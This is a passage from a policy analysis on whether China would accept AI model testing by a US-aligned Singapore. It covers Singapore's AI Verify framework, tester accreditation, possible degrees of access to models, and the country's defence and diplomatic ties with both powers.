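# Whether China Would Accept AI Testing by a US-Aligned Singapore

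## What Singapore tests and what China would be asked to accept

Singapore runs one of the best-known government programmes for testing AI systems. It has close defence ties with the United States and close economic and political ties with China, the two countries whose companies build the world's strongest AI models. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on limits for AI, each would want to know whether the other's models complied, but neither would readily let the other's engineers inspect its own. A third country might do the inspecting instead. Whether China and the United States would accept Singapore in that role depends a good deal on what the job involves, because Singapore's present programme is much less intrusive than an inspection of a great power's models would be.

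### AI Verify

The programme centres on AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems against governance principles such as fairness, robustness and human oversight. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, both government agencies, developed it. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022), in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, named ten organisations that had tried the toolkit or commented on it. Four of the ten were American technology companies (Amazon's cloud arm, Google, Meta and Microsoft), and none was Chinese.

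An AI Verify assessment combines technical tests, which run software against the model to produce measurements, with process checks, which review documents showing how the company built and supervises the system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* follows the 2022 pilot version through one principle, explainability, meaning that people can tell what drove a system's output. The criterion is that the developer can identify the factors behind a result. One procedure for testing this is to run SHAP, an open-source tool that estimates how much each input contributed, and those contributions are the metric. For a model that scores loan applications, SHAP might show that income raised a given score and a short credit history lowered it. For the process check, the company documents why it chose this model and what trade-offs it weighed. The framework allows for a threshold, or pass mark,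 but the pilot set none, on the ground that AI and the methods for testing it were changing too fast. A company therefore got measurements and a checklist of which documents it had and lacked, with no overall pass or fail.

The pilot assessed eight of eleven principles and ran technical tests on only three: explainability, robustness and fairness. For safety, the principle closest to what two rival powers would worry about, it relied on documents showing that the company had assessed its risks and dealt with the known ones. In 2025 IMDA extended the framework to generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation also offers Project Moonshot, an open-source kit for checking large language models for bias and harmful content.

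Companies run the toolkit on their own machines, so neither the model nor its data leaves the company. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that the framework sets no ethical standards of its own and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Businesses choose their own benchmarks and show that they meet them. This design suits firms that want to reassure customers without exposing trade secrets. It also means that AI Verify in its original form involved no Singaporean tester whom a foreign government would have to trust.

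### Who does the testing

Outside testers came in later, and most of them are private firms. IMDA writes the frameworks and guides. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit that Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) describes as an IMDA subsidiary, manages the tools and relations with industry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute contributes research. Specialist companies do the hands-on work, and the Foundation and IMDA pair many of them with clients through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

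By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. In one, Changi General Hospital worked with the firm Guardrails AI on a chatbot that junior doctors consult about diagnosis and dosing. In another, the firm Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two and in Thai written with Roman letters. These are finished products with narrow uses. A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid needs different tests and specialists, and none of the thirteen case studies the Foundation presented that month involved such tests.

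Singapore made two additions in 2026 that bring it closer to the role of an independent examiner. One is the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced in May and the Foundation launched on 14 October. It is meant to help businesses that had been told they should test their AI systems but didn't know whom to hire. They ask "who can I trust as a tester?", Teo said in remarks carried by The Edge Singapore. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

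The programme accredits testing firms and does not certify AI models. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria as a firm's competence in the particular tests it sells, its track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances and its capacity to take on work. Accreditation lasts twelve months and covers a documented scope, so a firm accredited only to test customer-service chatbots is not accredited to test anything else. The Foundation also warns buyers that a test describes a system on the day it was tested and does not cover later updates. That limit would matter a great deal between governments, because developers revise their models often and a clean result could be out of date within weeks.

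The other addition, which IMDA released the same day, is a guide to testing AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The guide emphasises logs because agents can fail in ways that the outcome doesn't show. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent handling an online sale that gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who checked only whether the sale was progressing could have missed the problem. Following an agent through its task requires more access than reading a chatbot's answers, and a foreign government's first doubts would be about that access.

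### Five degrees of acceptance

"Accepting" Singapore's testing could mean anything from co-signing a comparison of documents to withdrawing a product on Singapore's word. The possibilities fall into five degrees.

| Degree | What it involves | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping frameworks | Two bodies publish a document, also called a crosswalk, showing which items of one framework correspond to which items of another. | A company that has finished AI Verify's checks looks up which items of a Chinese framework the same evidence covers. |
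| Recognising commercial test results | Buyers or regulators rely on a test that someone ran under Singapore's framework. | A Chinese chatbot vendor shows an AI Verify report to a Singapore retailer and wins the contract. |
| Query access | Testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but do not see its internal parameters. | Before a release, a Chinese laboratory lets a Singapore team ask its model for help with a cyberattack and record the replies. |
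| Weight access | Testers receive the parameters, or weights, which would let them copy the model. | Under a treaty, a Chinese laboratory delivers its weights to a secure site in Singapore. |
| Being bound by the verdict | A government commits itself in advance to act on what the testers find. | Singapore reports that a model gives real help with building a biological weapon, and Beijing must block its release. |

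Singapore has already mapped AI Verify to a framework from a US agency and, in November 2026, mapped it to one from a Chinese state institute. A mapping does not commit either side to believing any test results.

The commercial degree covers both private sales and mutual recognition between countries. In the case of the chatbot vendor, the retailer accepts the test result and Beijing simply doesn't object. Mutual recognition would require far more of Beijing. Each country would accept the other's test results or certificates without repeating the test, so the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator with which companies register public generative AI services, would have to take a Singapore result in place of its own. A Chinese firm's use of a Singapore test report to make sales is therefore weak evidence of what the regulator would do.

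Testers need China's consent for query or weight access only when a model is not already public. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Anyone in Singapore with enough computing power can download and test these models. China's permission matters for closed models and for versions that have not left the laboratory. Testing before release could also do the most good, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

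China would give up more with each deeper level of access, up to the model weights. Accepting a binding verdict is a somewhat different concession, because it concerns what happens after a test rather than how deeply the tester looks. Beijing could in principle agree to be bound by findings from query access alone, or hand over weights for a study whose conclusions it remained free to ignore.

### Competence, honesty and secrecy

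Teo's question about whom to trust is fairly simple for a hospital buying a chatbot test. A government would have to ask it about three things: whether the tester is competent enough to find what is wrong with a model, whether it would report its findings honestly when a powerful friend would prefer a different answer, and whether it can keep what it learned from reaching anyone else, including through theft.

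A tester can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Singapore's accreditation criteria mostly assess competence, though a firm's track record also gives some evidence of honesty. They do not address whether a firm could keep a Chinese laboratory's secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and a scheme for commercial buyers has little reason to. Singapore's ties with the United States bear on honesty and secrecy, but give Beijing no reason to doubt the skill of Singapore's engineers.

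The importance of each kind of trust also depends on the degree of acceptance. A retailer reading a test report needs the tester to be competent and honest. A tester with query access must also keep secrets, because it might discover a prompt that attackers could use to strip away a model's safeguards. If the tester has access to the model's weights, secrecy matters most, since one leak gives away the whole model. If the verdict is binding, honesty becomes the main concern, because a slanted finding could keep a Chinese product off the market while an American competitor sold freely.

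AI Verify's self-testing avoids the secrecy problem by leaving everything with the company, so anyone who reads the report must trust the company that tested itself. That arrangement would be close to useless between rival powers, who would bring in a tester because they doubt each other's word. Singapore would therefore have to take on the secrecy problem that AI Verify, its best-known product, was built to avoid.

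### Where US–China talks stand

The US and China are talking about AI but have agreed on little so far. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported. The first session took place by late September, around Xi's state visit to Washington. That summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did publish matching statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House version says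 "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" because Trump dislikes the term "AI". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Some outside advisers want the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends exchanging technical best practices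 and avoiding anything that resembles arms control.

The September statements on the dialogue do not provide for either country to test the other's models, or for a third country to do it for them. Someone may have proposed Singapore elsewhere, but it has no role in those statements, and whether China would accept testing by Singapore is hypothetical for now.

There are four views on whether Beijing would accept testing by Singapore. One is that it would refuse because Singapore's ties to the United States mean Chinese secrets could reach Washington through the testers. Another is that it would accept because Singapore has long been useful to China without being hostile to it. A third is that Singapore's friendships hardly matter, because Beijing would not let any foreigner judge its most advanced models. The fourth is that the choice of tester would matter much less if China could check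 the results for itself.

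## The case that China would refuse because of Singapore's ties to the United States

Singapore lets American warships and aircraft use its bases, buys its most advanced fighter jets from the United States and trains some of its aircrews there. A Chinese laboratory that let testers in Singapore examine an unreleased model would be giving access to a close military partner of China's main rival. On this view, Beijing would forbid the testing however skilled the testers were.

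This argument has no well-known advocate. It draws on writing about Singapore's foreign policy, and its application to AI testing is an inference. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, call Singapore and the Philippines "longtime U.S. security allies", but they also urge Southeast Asian governments to keep working with both powers. Chong Ja Ian (2026), in *Le dilemme de Singapour*, likens Singapore to Vienna and Helsinki fifty years ago, neutral ground where rival powers could meet, and warns that it may have to choose. Singapore is less neutral than Austria and Finland were in one respect, because it has American warships stationed in its ports and they did not.

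### Access, aircraft and training

The defence relationship is based on a 1990 memorandum signed by Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, and US Vice-President Dan Quayle. A fact sheet from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), *2019 Protocol of Amendment to the 1990 Memorandum of Understanding* (2019), gives the terms and later additions.

| Date | Agreement | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
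| November 1990 | Memorandum on US use of facilities | American forces may use Singapore's military facilities for transit and logistics. |
| November 1998 | Addendum to the memorandum | American forces may also use Changi Naval Base. |
| July 2005 | Strategic Framework Agreement, with a Defence Cooperation Agreement | The United States recognises Singapore as a "Major Security Cooperation Partner". A separate protocol extends the memorandum for 15 years. |
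| December 2015 | Enhanced Defence Cooperation Agreement | Cooperation expands into cyber defence, biosecurity, communications and disaster relief. |
| September 2019 | Second protocol of amendment | The memorandum runs for another 15 years. |

Under the 2005 package, Singapore and the United States also carry out joint research projects and share defence technology, and their senior defence officials meet every year, according to MINDEF's *The Strategic Framework Agreement* (2005). The 2019 renewal gives American forces access until 2035. A maritime observer cited in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore renews military bases pact with US* expected China to view the renewal with some trepidation.

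China can see how the US military uses its access to Singapore. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Singapore Relations* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes Singapore's Changi naval base as one of the few in the world that can accommodate an American aircraft carrier. A US Navy logistics command works from Singapore. Small American warships and P-8 maritime patrol aircraft stationed there have patrolled the South China Sea, most of which China claims.

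Singapore's own forces also rely on American equipment. In 2020 the State Department approved the sale of up to twelve F-35B stealth fighters for an estimated $2.75 billion, according to the Pentagon's arms sales agency (DSCA, 2020). In 2024 Singapore said it would buy eight more F-35s, which would bring its fleet to twenty. Washington then approved the sale of up to four P-8A patrol aircraft, a model the US Navy already flies from Singapore, with torpedoes, for about $2.3 billion (DSCA, *Singapore*, 2026).

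The Congressional Research Service counts more than 1,000 Singaporean military personnel at American bases for training, exercises and courses. Singapore's air force opened its first training detachment in the United States in 1988, and MINDEF's *Singapore and US Sign Agreement for Fighter Training Detachment in Guam* mentions others in Idaho and Arizona. In October 2025 the State Department approved a further $353 million of construction for Singapore at Ebbing, an air base in Arkansas, according to DSCA's *Singapore* (2025). No other foreign military is as much a part of Singaporean officers' working lives, though Singapore also sends fighters to Australia, India and Thailand. It has good reason to train abroad, since it is a small country with little airspace.

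### Intelligence and AI cooperation

There is less public evidence about intelligence cooperation. *Strategic Defense Cooperation* (Truong, 2025) lists intelligence sharing among the ties between Singapore and the United States from 2004 to 2024. In 2013 the Sydney Morning Herald reported, based on documents leaked by the former US contractor Edward Snowden, that Singapore's intelligence services had helped American and Australian agencies tap undersea cables. If the report was right, Singapore has already helped Washington with the kind of intelligence collection a Chinese laboratory would fear. In 2021 Singapore and the United States signed three memoranda on cybersecurity.

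Singapore and the United States have also agreed to work together on AI testing. In October 2023 they held the first session of an annual dialogue on critical and emerging technologies, whose topics include AI, quantum technology and defence innovation. They announced the mapping between AI Verify and an American framework, and said they intended to set up an AI Governance Group to exchange information. They also promised more joint research on AI safety and security, including "testing, validation, and certification". The quotation comes from MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), a release from Singapore's digital ministry.

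So Beijing would want Singapore to do independently a job similar to one Singapore has promised to do with the US government. The 2023 plans cover methods and general information about risks, and the announcement doesn't provide for sharing test results from another country's model. A Chinese security official would probably be only slightly reassured, since people who develop tests together also talk about the results.

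### Singapore's signature on Pax Silica

The most recent evidence for this argument is that Singapore joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI and technology supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists it among the seven countries that signed the declaration in December 2025, with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory until the Philippines joined in April 2026. In Ang (2025), *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called Singapore "precisely the kind of 'trusted node'" that the United States was looking for.

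The declaration does not name China, but China is clearly its target. The version printed in December 2025 in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* commits signatories to reducing "coercive dependencies". It also calls for them to coordinate in protecting sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern", and for data centres free of such countries' control. A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government site is milder. It describes the dependencies as "excessive" instead of "coercive" and does not mention countries of concern. It is unclear which version Singapore signed. Both list frontier foundation models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among the technologies for signatories to work on together, and both support a "trusted ecosystem" of AI developers. If Singapore's government has agreed to favour trusted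 developers, Beijing may ask how Singaporean testers would treat other developers.

Singapore has played down the commitment. MDDI (2025) described the declaration as non-binding. A member of parliament asked what the government was contributing, which Singaporean companies were involved and how it would measure success. MDDI (2026) replied without naming a contribution, company or target. It mentioned cooperation for mutual benefit and possible opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure.

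Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, reads Singapore's signing of Pax Silica as hedging, or building ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. She describes it as an easy way for a country whose economy leans towards China to avoid overcommitting to Beijing. China also does not seem to rule out working with signatories in general. Kazakhstan signed in June 2026 and joined the World AI Cooperation Organization that Xi launched in July, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If Beijing accepts a signatory as a partner in its own AI organisation, the signature alone can't explain a refusal to work with Singapore.

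### How secrets could reach Washington

Singapore's close military ties to the United States would be a reason for China to refuse an AI test only if Beijing thought the ties gave Washington a way to reach the secrets or the findings, whether with Singapore's help, without its knowledge or against its will.

If a Chinese laboratory gave a Singapore team query access to an unreleased model for a month, American intelligence agencies would want whatever the team learned about the model's hacking ability and the gaps in its safeguards. An official in Singapore might pass some of it on in good faith, believing that security partners should warn each other about dangerous new capabilities. Beijing also seems to be growing more protective of China's best systems. According to the same Reuters report, it was considering limits on overseas access to some of them.

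A written promise of confidentiality would help only if Singapore could keep it, and a foreign intelligence service can infiltrate an institution without the host government's agreement. The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a company in Switzerland, whose neutrality is much older and more formal than anything Singapore could offer. Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used a classified CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their stake in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

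A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. Some customers had presumably chosen a Swiss supplier because they didn't want to rely on either Cold War bloc. China and the Soviet Union never bought the machines because they suspected the firm's Western connections. Chinese officials could fairly conclude that distrusting a neutral supplier had protected their country.

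The Crypto AG case is not evidence of how Singapore behaves, though, and a testing firm in Geneva, Abu Dhabi or São Paulo could also have a hidden owner or a bribed engineer. If that possibility is enough for Beijing to refuse, it will refuse every foreign tester, and Singapore's American ties will not be the reason. The ties matter only to the extent that they make a leak more likely than it would be elsewhere. They probably do, since American and Singaporean officials already have regular channels for sharing information about AI security, and their armed forces cooperate on cyber defence. The objection hardly applies, however, to the many Chinese models whose weights are already public.

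### Whether the findings would favour the United States

A tester can favor one side without lying, because it chooses which dangers to look for, how long to spend on each and when to call a result serious. If Singapore's engineers develop their methods with American colleagues, they may come to share American ideas of what counts as a dangerous model. They might, for example, spend weeks testing whether a Chinese model helps with hacking and only an afternoon testing whether an American one does.

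The evidence that Singapore would unfairly mark down Chinese companies is weak. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at the end of a visit to China in November 2026 that Singapore wanted to stay open to American, Chinese and other foreign technologies (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He gave the example of self-driving cars. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. Politicians say such things whether or not they are true, but Singapore also has a commercial reason to treat Chinese companies fairly. If it got a reputation for marking them down, its test reports would lose their value to those companies and to anyone who sells to them.

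Singaporeans in general don't lean towards the United States either. A 2026 Pew survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 73% viewed China favourably and 34% the United States. Simanjuntak reports that in the survey of Southeast Asian opinion by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents chose China when told to pick one of the two, up from 47.1% a year earlier. She attributes the result largely to trade and partly to anxiety about American tariffs. Public opinion doesn't determine defence policy, and Singapore's military cooperation with the United States has deepened for two decades. But the polls make it hard to argue that a testing team drawn from Singapore's population would favour American companies by habit.

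A slanted finding is also easier to catch than a leak. If Singapore reported that a Chinese model gave real help with a biological weapon, the model's developer could run the same prompts and compare the answers. It would still have to argue about how serious the answers were, and it would need to see how the testers had treated American models. But a Chinese company might be unable to tell for years that its secrets had reached Washington. The risk of a leak therefore gives Beijing a better reason to refuse than the risk of a slanted finding.

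### What Washington could force Singapore to do

The third fear is that Washington would force Singapore to choose sides, however good Singapore's intentions. An American official who wanted to see a test file or delay an awkward finding would have several sources of leverage. Singapore's F-35s will need American parts and software for as long as they fly, and American companies are the largest foreign investors in Singapore, with an investment stock of $309 billion in 2022.

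Washington can also restrict Singapore's access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. It later lifted the order, but Wong and colleagues say the order showed that Washington can cut other countries off whenever it wants. Simanjuntak adds that it came without warning, and that India, another Pax Silica signatory, afterwards asked for reassurance that it wouldn't happen again. A testing centre in Singapore that had agreed to compare American models with Chinese ones could suddenly have been unable to test the American ones.

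American pressure on partners to pick a side has also grown. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, said he wasn't interested in a "purity test" over partners' dealings with China. By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The draft did not name Singapore, and Reuters could not establish when, or in what form, Washington would send it. *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (Chen, 2026) argues more broadly that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips at its partners' expense.

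Singapore has given Washington some of what it wants. In Beijing in November, Wong warned against abusing Singapore's trusted position to get around American export controls (Yew, 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). A Chinese reader could take this as proof that Singapore enforces American policy, but Singapore could equally be acting as a trading hub protecting its own access to chips.

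Singapore does refuse some American demands. In July 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of 12.5% on Singapore and 53 other countries, alleging that they had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Singapore rejected the allegation. China, Singapore's largest trading partner, can also put pressure on it. If both powers can hurt Singapore, it has a reason to report honestly to both.

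That balance is only partly reassuring, because Beijing can punish Singapore for giving in to American pressure only if it finds out. It would notice a changed verdict much sooner than a copied file, so Chinese pressure would do more to keep Singapore's findings honest than to protect Chinese secrets. American pressure is therefore the most convincing of the three fears when it comes to weight access. It doesn't require Singapore to be dishonest, and Washington's recent conduct makes it easy to imagine.

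### Quarrels between Singapore and China

People who doubt that Singapore could be neutral often cite its disputes with China. The longest-running is over Taiwan, which China regards as its territory. Singapore follows a one-China policy, but its troops train on the island under a 1975 agreement. On 23 November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of Singapore's Terrex armoured troop carriers, which were returning from an exercise in Taiwan on a commercial ship. China's foreign ministry protested about Singapore's military contacts with Taiwan. Hong Kong returned the vehicles in January 2017.

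The seizure showed that Beijing would put pressure on Singapore over an issue it cared about enough. It is weaker evidence that Beijing sees Singapore as an American agent, because the complaint was about Taiwan and the quarrel was over in about two months. Singapore got its vehicles back and kept training in Taiwan. A dispute over a Chinese AI model might also bring a sharp penalty followed by a return to normal relations, but a laboratory that lost control of its model weights could not make them secret again.

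In two spying cases, Singapore or the United States was the target instead. In August 2017 Singapore cancelled the residency of Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, and ordered him to leave. It accused him of working with foreign intelligence agents to influence Singapore's policy and public opinion. It did not name the country, but most commentators took it to be China. Huang denied the accusation. In July 2020 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in a US court to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had used a fake consultancy and online job advertisements to find Americans with access to sensitive information, and paid some of them to write reports. The court sentenced him to 14 months in prison, and Singapore detained him when he returned.

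These cases suggest that Singapore's security service would closely watch any Chinese engineers who came to Singapore with a model, and that it cooperates with its American counterparts when Chinese spying is involved. They don't support the claim that Singapore leaks Chinese secrets. They would also worry US officials, because Chinese intelligence could try to recruit someone inside a Singaporean testing team.

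### Why the ties may not be decisive

Calling Singapore an "ally" of the United States overstates the relationship. Neither country has a treaty duty to fight for the other, and American forces have access to Singapore's facilities, largely on rotation, but no base of their own there. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers rank the partnership among the strongest in the region, but it also describes Singapore as warning Washington against trying to "contain" China. A formal ally such as Japan or Australia would find it harder to give that warning.

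Singapore also has defence ties with China. The two countries signed an agreement on defence exchanges in 2008 and upgraded it in October 2019, less than a month after Singapore renewed the American memorandum. The new version provided for regular meetings of defence ministers, larger joint exercises and mutual logistics support. In 2023 the two countries agreed to set up a secure telephone line between their defence leaders. These ties are much weaker than Singapore's ties with the United States. Singapore flies no Chinese fighters and has no network of training detachments in China. But the exchanges show that China's armed forces will deal with Singapore's while knowing how close Singapore is to the Pentagon.

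Chinese criticism of American pressure has also fallen mainly on Washington, not its partners. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the draft letter a futile gamble and presented the countries it was aimed at as targets of coercion. If Beijing sees Singapore as a country under pressure rather than an adversary, it has a reason to keep Singapore close but also to keep its most valuable secrets out of the country. Those secrets would be less safe in a place that Washington can coerce.

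Beijing's actions so far fit that reading. In November 2026, eleven months after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, completed its mapping with Singapore. Premier Li Qiang and Wong welcomed it when they met in Beijing, according to the Singapore foreign ministry statement that Yew cites. Singapore's American ties did not prevent the two sides from comparing two sets of documents, but the exercise did not entrust Singapore with any Chinese secrets.

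## The case that China would accept because of its record with Singapore

China has deepened its official ties with Singapore despite knowing for decades that American warships use Singapore's ports and that Singaporean pilots train in the United States. In 2023 the two countries upgraded their relationship to an "All-Round High-Quality Future-Oriented Partnership", a phrase Chinese officials still use at nearly every meeting. If China can accept Singapore's military ties with the United States, the argument goes, it could accept Singaporean AI testers too.

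The timing supports the argument. In October 2023 Singapore and Washington announced their joint work on AI, and two months later Singapore and China announced a dialogue on digital policy, whose first session covered AI governance. In December 2025 Singapore signed both the Pax Silica declaration and 27 agreements with China. Those agreements are weak evidence, because officials had presumably prepared them well before. But over the following year Beijing could have shown displeasure, and instead it invited Singapore to join its new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Singapore was still considering the invitation in September 2026, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

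China has even relied on Singapore to host talks with Taiwan. In April 1993 Singapore hosted the first high-level talks between semi-official bodies from the two sides. In November 2015 Xi Jinping met Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, there, in the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949. By then Singapore's troops had been training in Taiwan for forty years. A host with close ties to both Washington and Taipei could have listened in, and Beijing accepted that risk. But Singapore only provided the venue. It did not rule on who was right, and neither side had to show it anything secret.

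### Official cooperation since 2023

The main forum for official cooperation is the Joint Council for Bilateral Cooperation, co-chaired each year by a Singaporean deputy prime minister and a Chinese vice-premier. The two sides reached 19 agreements there in 2022, according to EDB, then 24 in 2023 and 25 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Singapore And China Sign 25 Agreements In Trade, Finance And Maritime* (2024). *Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum* (Lim, 2026) reports 27 in 2025 and 29 in November 2026.

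Much of this cooperation is routine. The 2026 agreements include a renewed memorandum on trade in services, a new agreement between public health agencies, and steps towards importing poultry, pork and eggs from the Chinese province of Hainan, according to *Singapore, China ink 29 new deals at JCBC* (Lim, 2026). In 2025, AI was one of several fields for joint research, alongside precision medicine and healthy ageing (Batam News Asia, 2025). The rising number of agreements shows that the two governments keep finding new ways to cooperate, but it is poor evidence of whether either would trust the other with secret information.

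Three government-to-government projects in China show a longer commitment: an industrial park begun in Suzhou in 1994, an eco-city in Tianjin, and a transport and finance initiative in Chongqing. In Suzhou, Beijing let Singapore plan the park and teach local officials how to run it. But the city government also promoted a rival park, and in 2001 Singapore's consortium cut its stake from 65% to 35%. China was willing to learn from Singapore but kept the power to ignore its advice. AI testing would require more from China, because the findings would be of little use to Washington if Beijing could accept only the ones it liked.

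### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Singapore and China discuss AI mainly through the Digital Policy Dialogue, which Li Qiang and Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, agreed in April 2023 to create. A Singaporean minister and the head of China's National Data Administration chair it. The table covers the dialogue's three sessions, based on MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024) and *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025), and Lim's *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore* (2026). It also includes a separate meeting between IMDA and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), based on the CAC's own notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026).

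| Date and place | Meeting | What it covered on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2024, Beijing | First Digital Policy Dialogue | A working group on AI governance agreed to promote learning between companies and research institutions, and to improve understanding of each country's framework. |
| 28 September 2025, Chongqing | Second Digital Policy Dialogue | Participants discussed using AI to cut costs in logistics and trade. Singapore explained its national AI strategy. |
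| 18 November 2026, Beijing | CAC and IMDA | Officials discussed AI policies, standards and practice, AI safety and risks, and international cooperation on governance. |
| 22 November 2026, Singapore | Third Digital Policy Dialogue | Officials discussed how to help businesses follow both countries' AI rules and said they had finished mapping their frameworks. |

The meeting with the CAC is the most encouraging for the case for acceptance, because a Singapore result could replace a Chinese one only if that regulator agreed. The participants were department heads, well below ministerial level. The CAC's two-sentence notice says they "reached consensus" on deepening cooperation in AI governance, but it does not mention testing or shared results. Its wording on safety is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The officials may have discussed chatbots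 that give dangerous medical advice, foreign spies stealing models, or both.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was in China that week for the APEC summit, and stayed to meet its leaders. On 20 November Xi told him that the two countries should be "sincere friends who trust each other" (相互信任的真诚朋友) and should produce "landmark" results in fields including AI, according to *习近平会见新加坡总理黄循财* (赵 and 胡, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that the CAC republished. Quotations from Chinese sources here are translations. According to the same report, Wong reaffirmed Singapore's one-China policy and its opposition to Taiwan independence. *李强同新加坡总理黄循财会谈* (孙, 2026) reports that Li asked the next day for mutual support on "core interests and major concerns". Trust in these exchanges largely means confidence that Singapore will not cross China on matters such as Taiwan. Beijing could have that confidence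 and still doubt that a laboratory in Singapore could keep an American intelligence service out of the laboratory's computers.

Singapore's account of the meeting with Li contains more about AI than China's. Yew reports that, according to Singapore's foreign ministry, the two leaders discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety. Xinhua's report mentions AI only as a field for cooperation, in a list with clean energy, connectivity and finance. Official reports leave a lot out, so the omission doesn't contradict Singapore's account, but it does suggest that Singapore was keener than China to publicise their work on AI safety.

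Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang followed the same pattern when he visited Singapore a few days later. *丁薛祥会见新加坡总理黄循财* (毛 and 赵, 2026) reports that he offered Wong "mutually beneficial cooperation" in AI and green development. Xinhua's *China to expand cooperation with Singapore in technology, digital economy, AI* (2026) reports that at the Joint Council he listed AI among "emerging fields", along with the digital economy and green industries. Chinese leaders discussed AI with Singapore mostly as an industry to develop together.

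After the third Digital Policy Dialogue, the Chinese side promised to strengthen "mutual recognition" (互认) of rules for governing data, according to Yicai's *中新数字政策对话机制第三次会议在新加坡召开* (2026). The article, a short summary of the National Data Administration's account, doesn't mention AI. Official cooperation on AI has reached only the first degree of acceptance, the mapping of frameworks.

### Where China already relies on Singapore's checks

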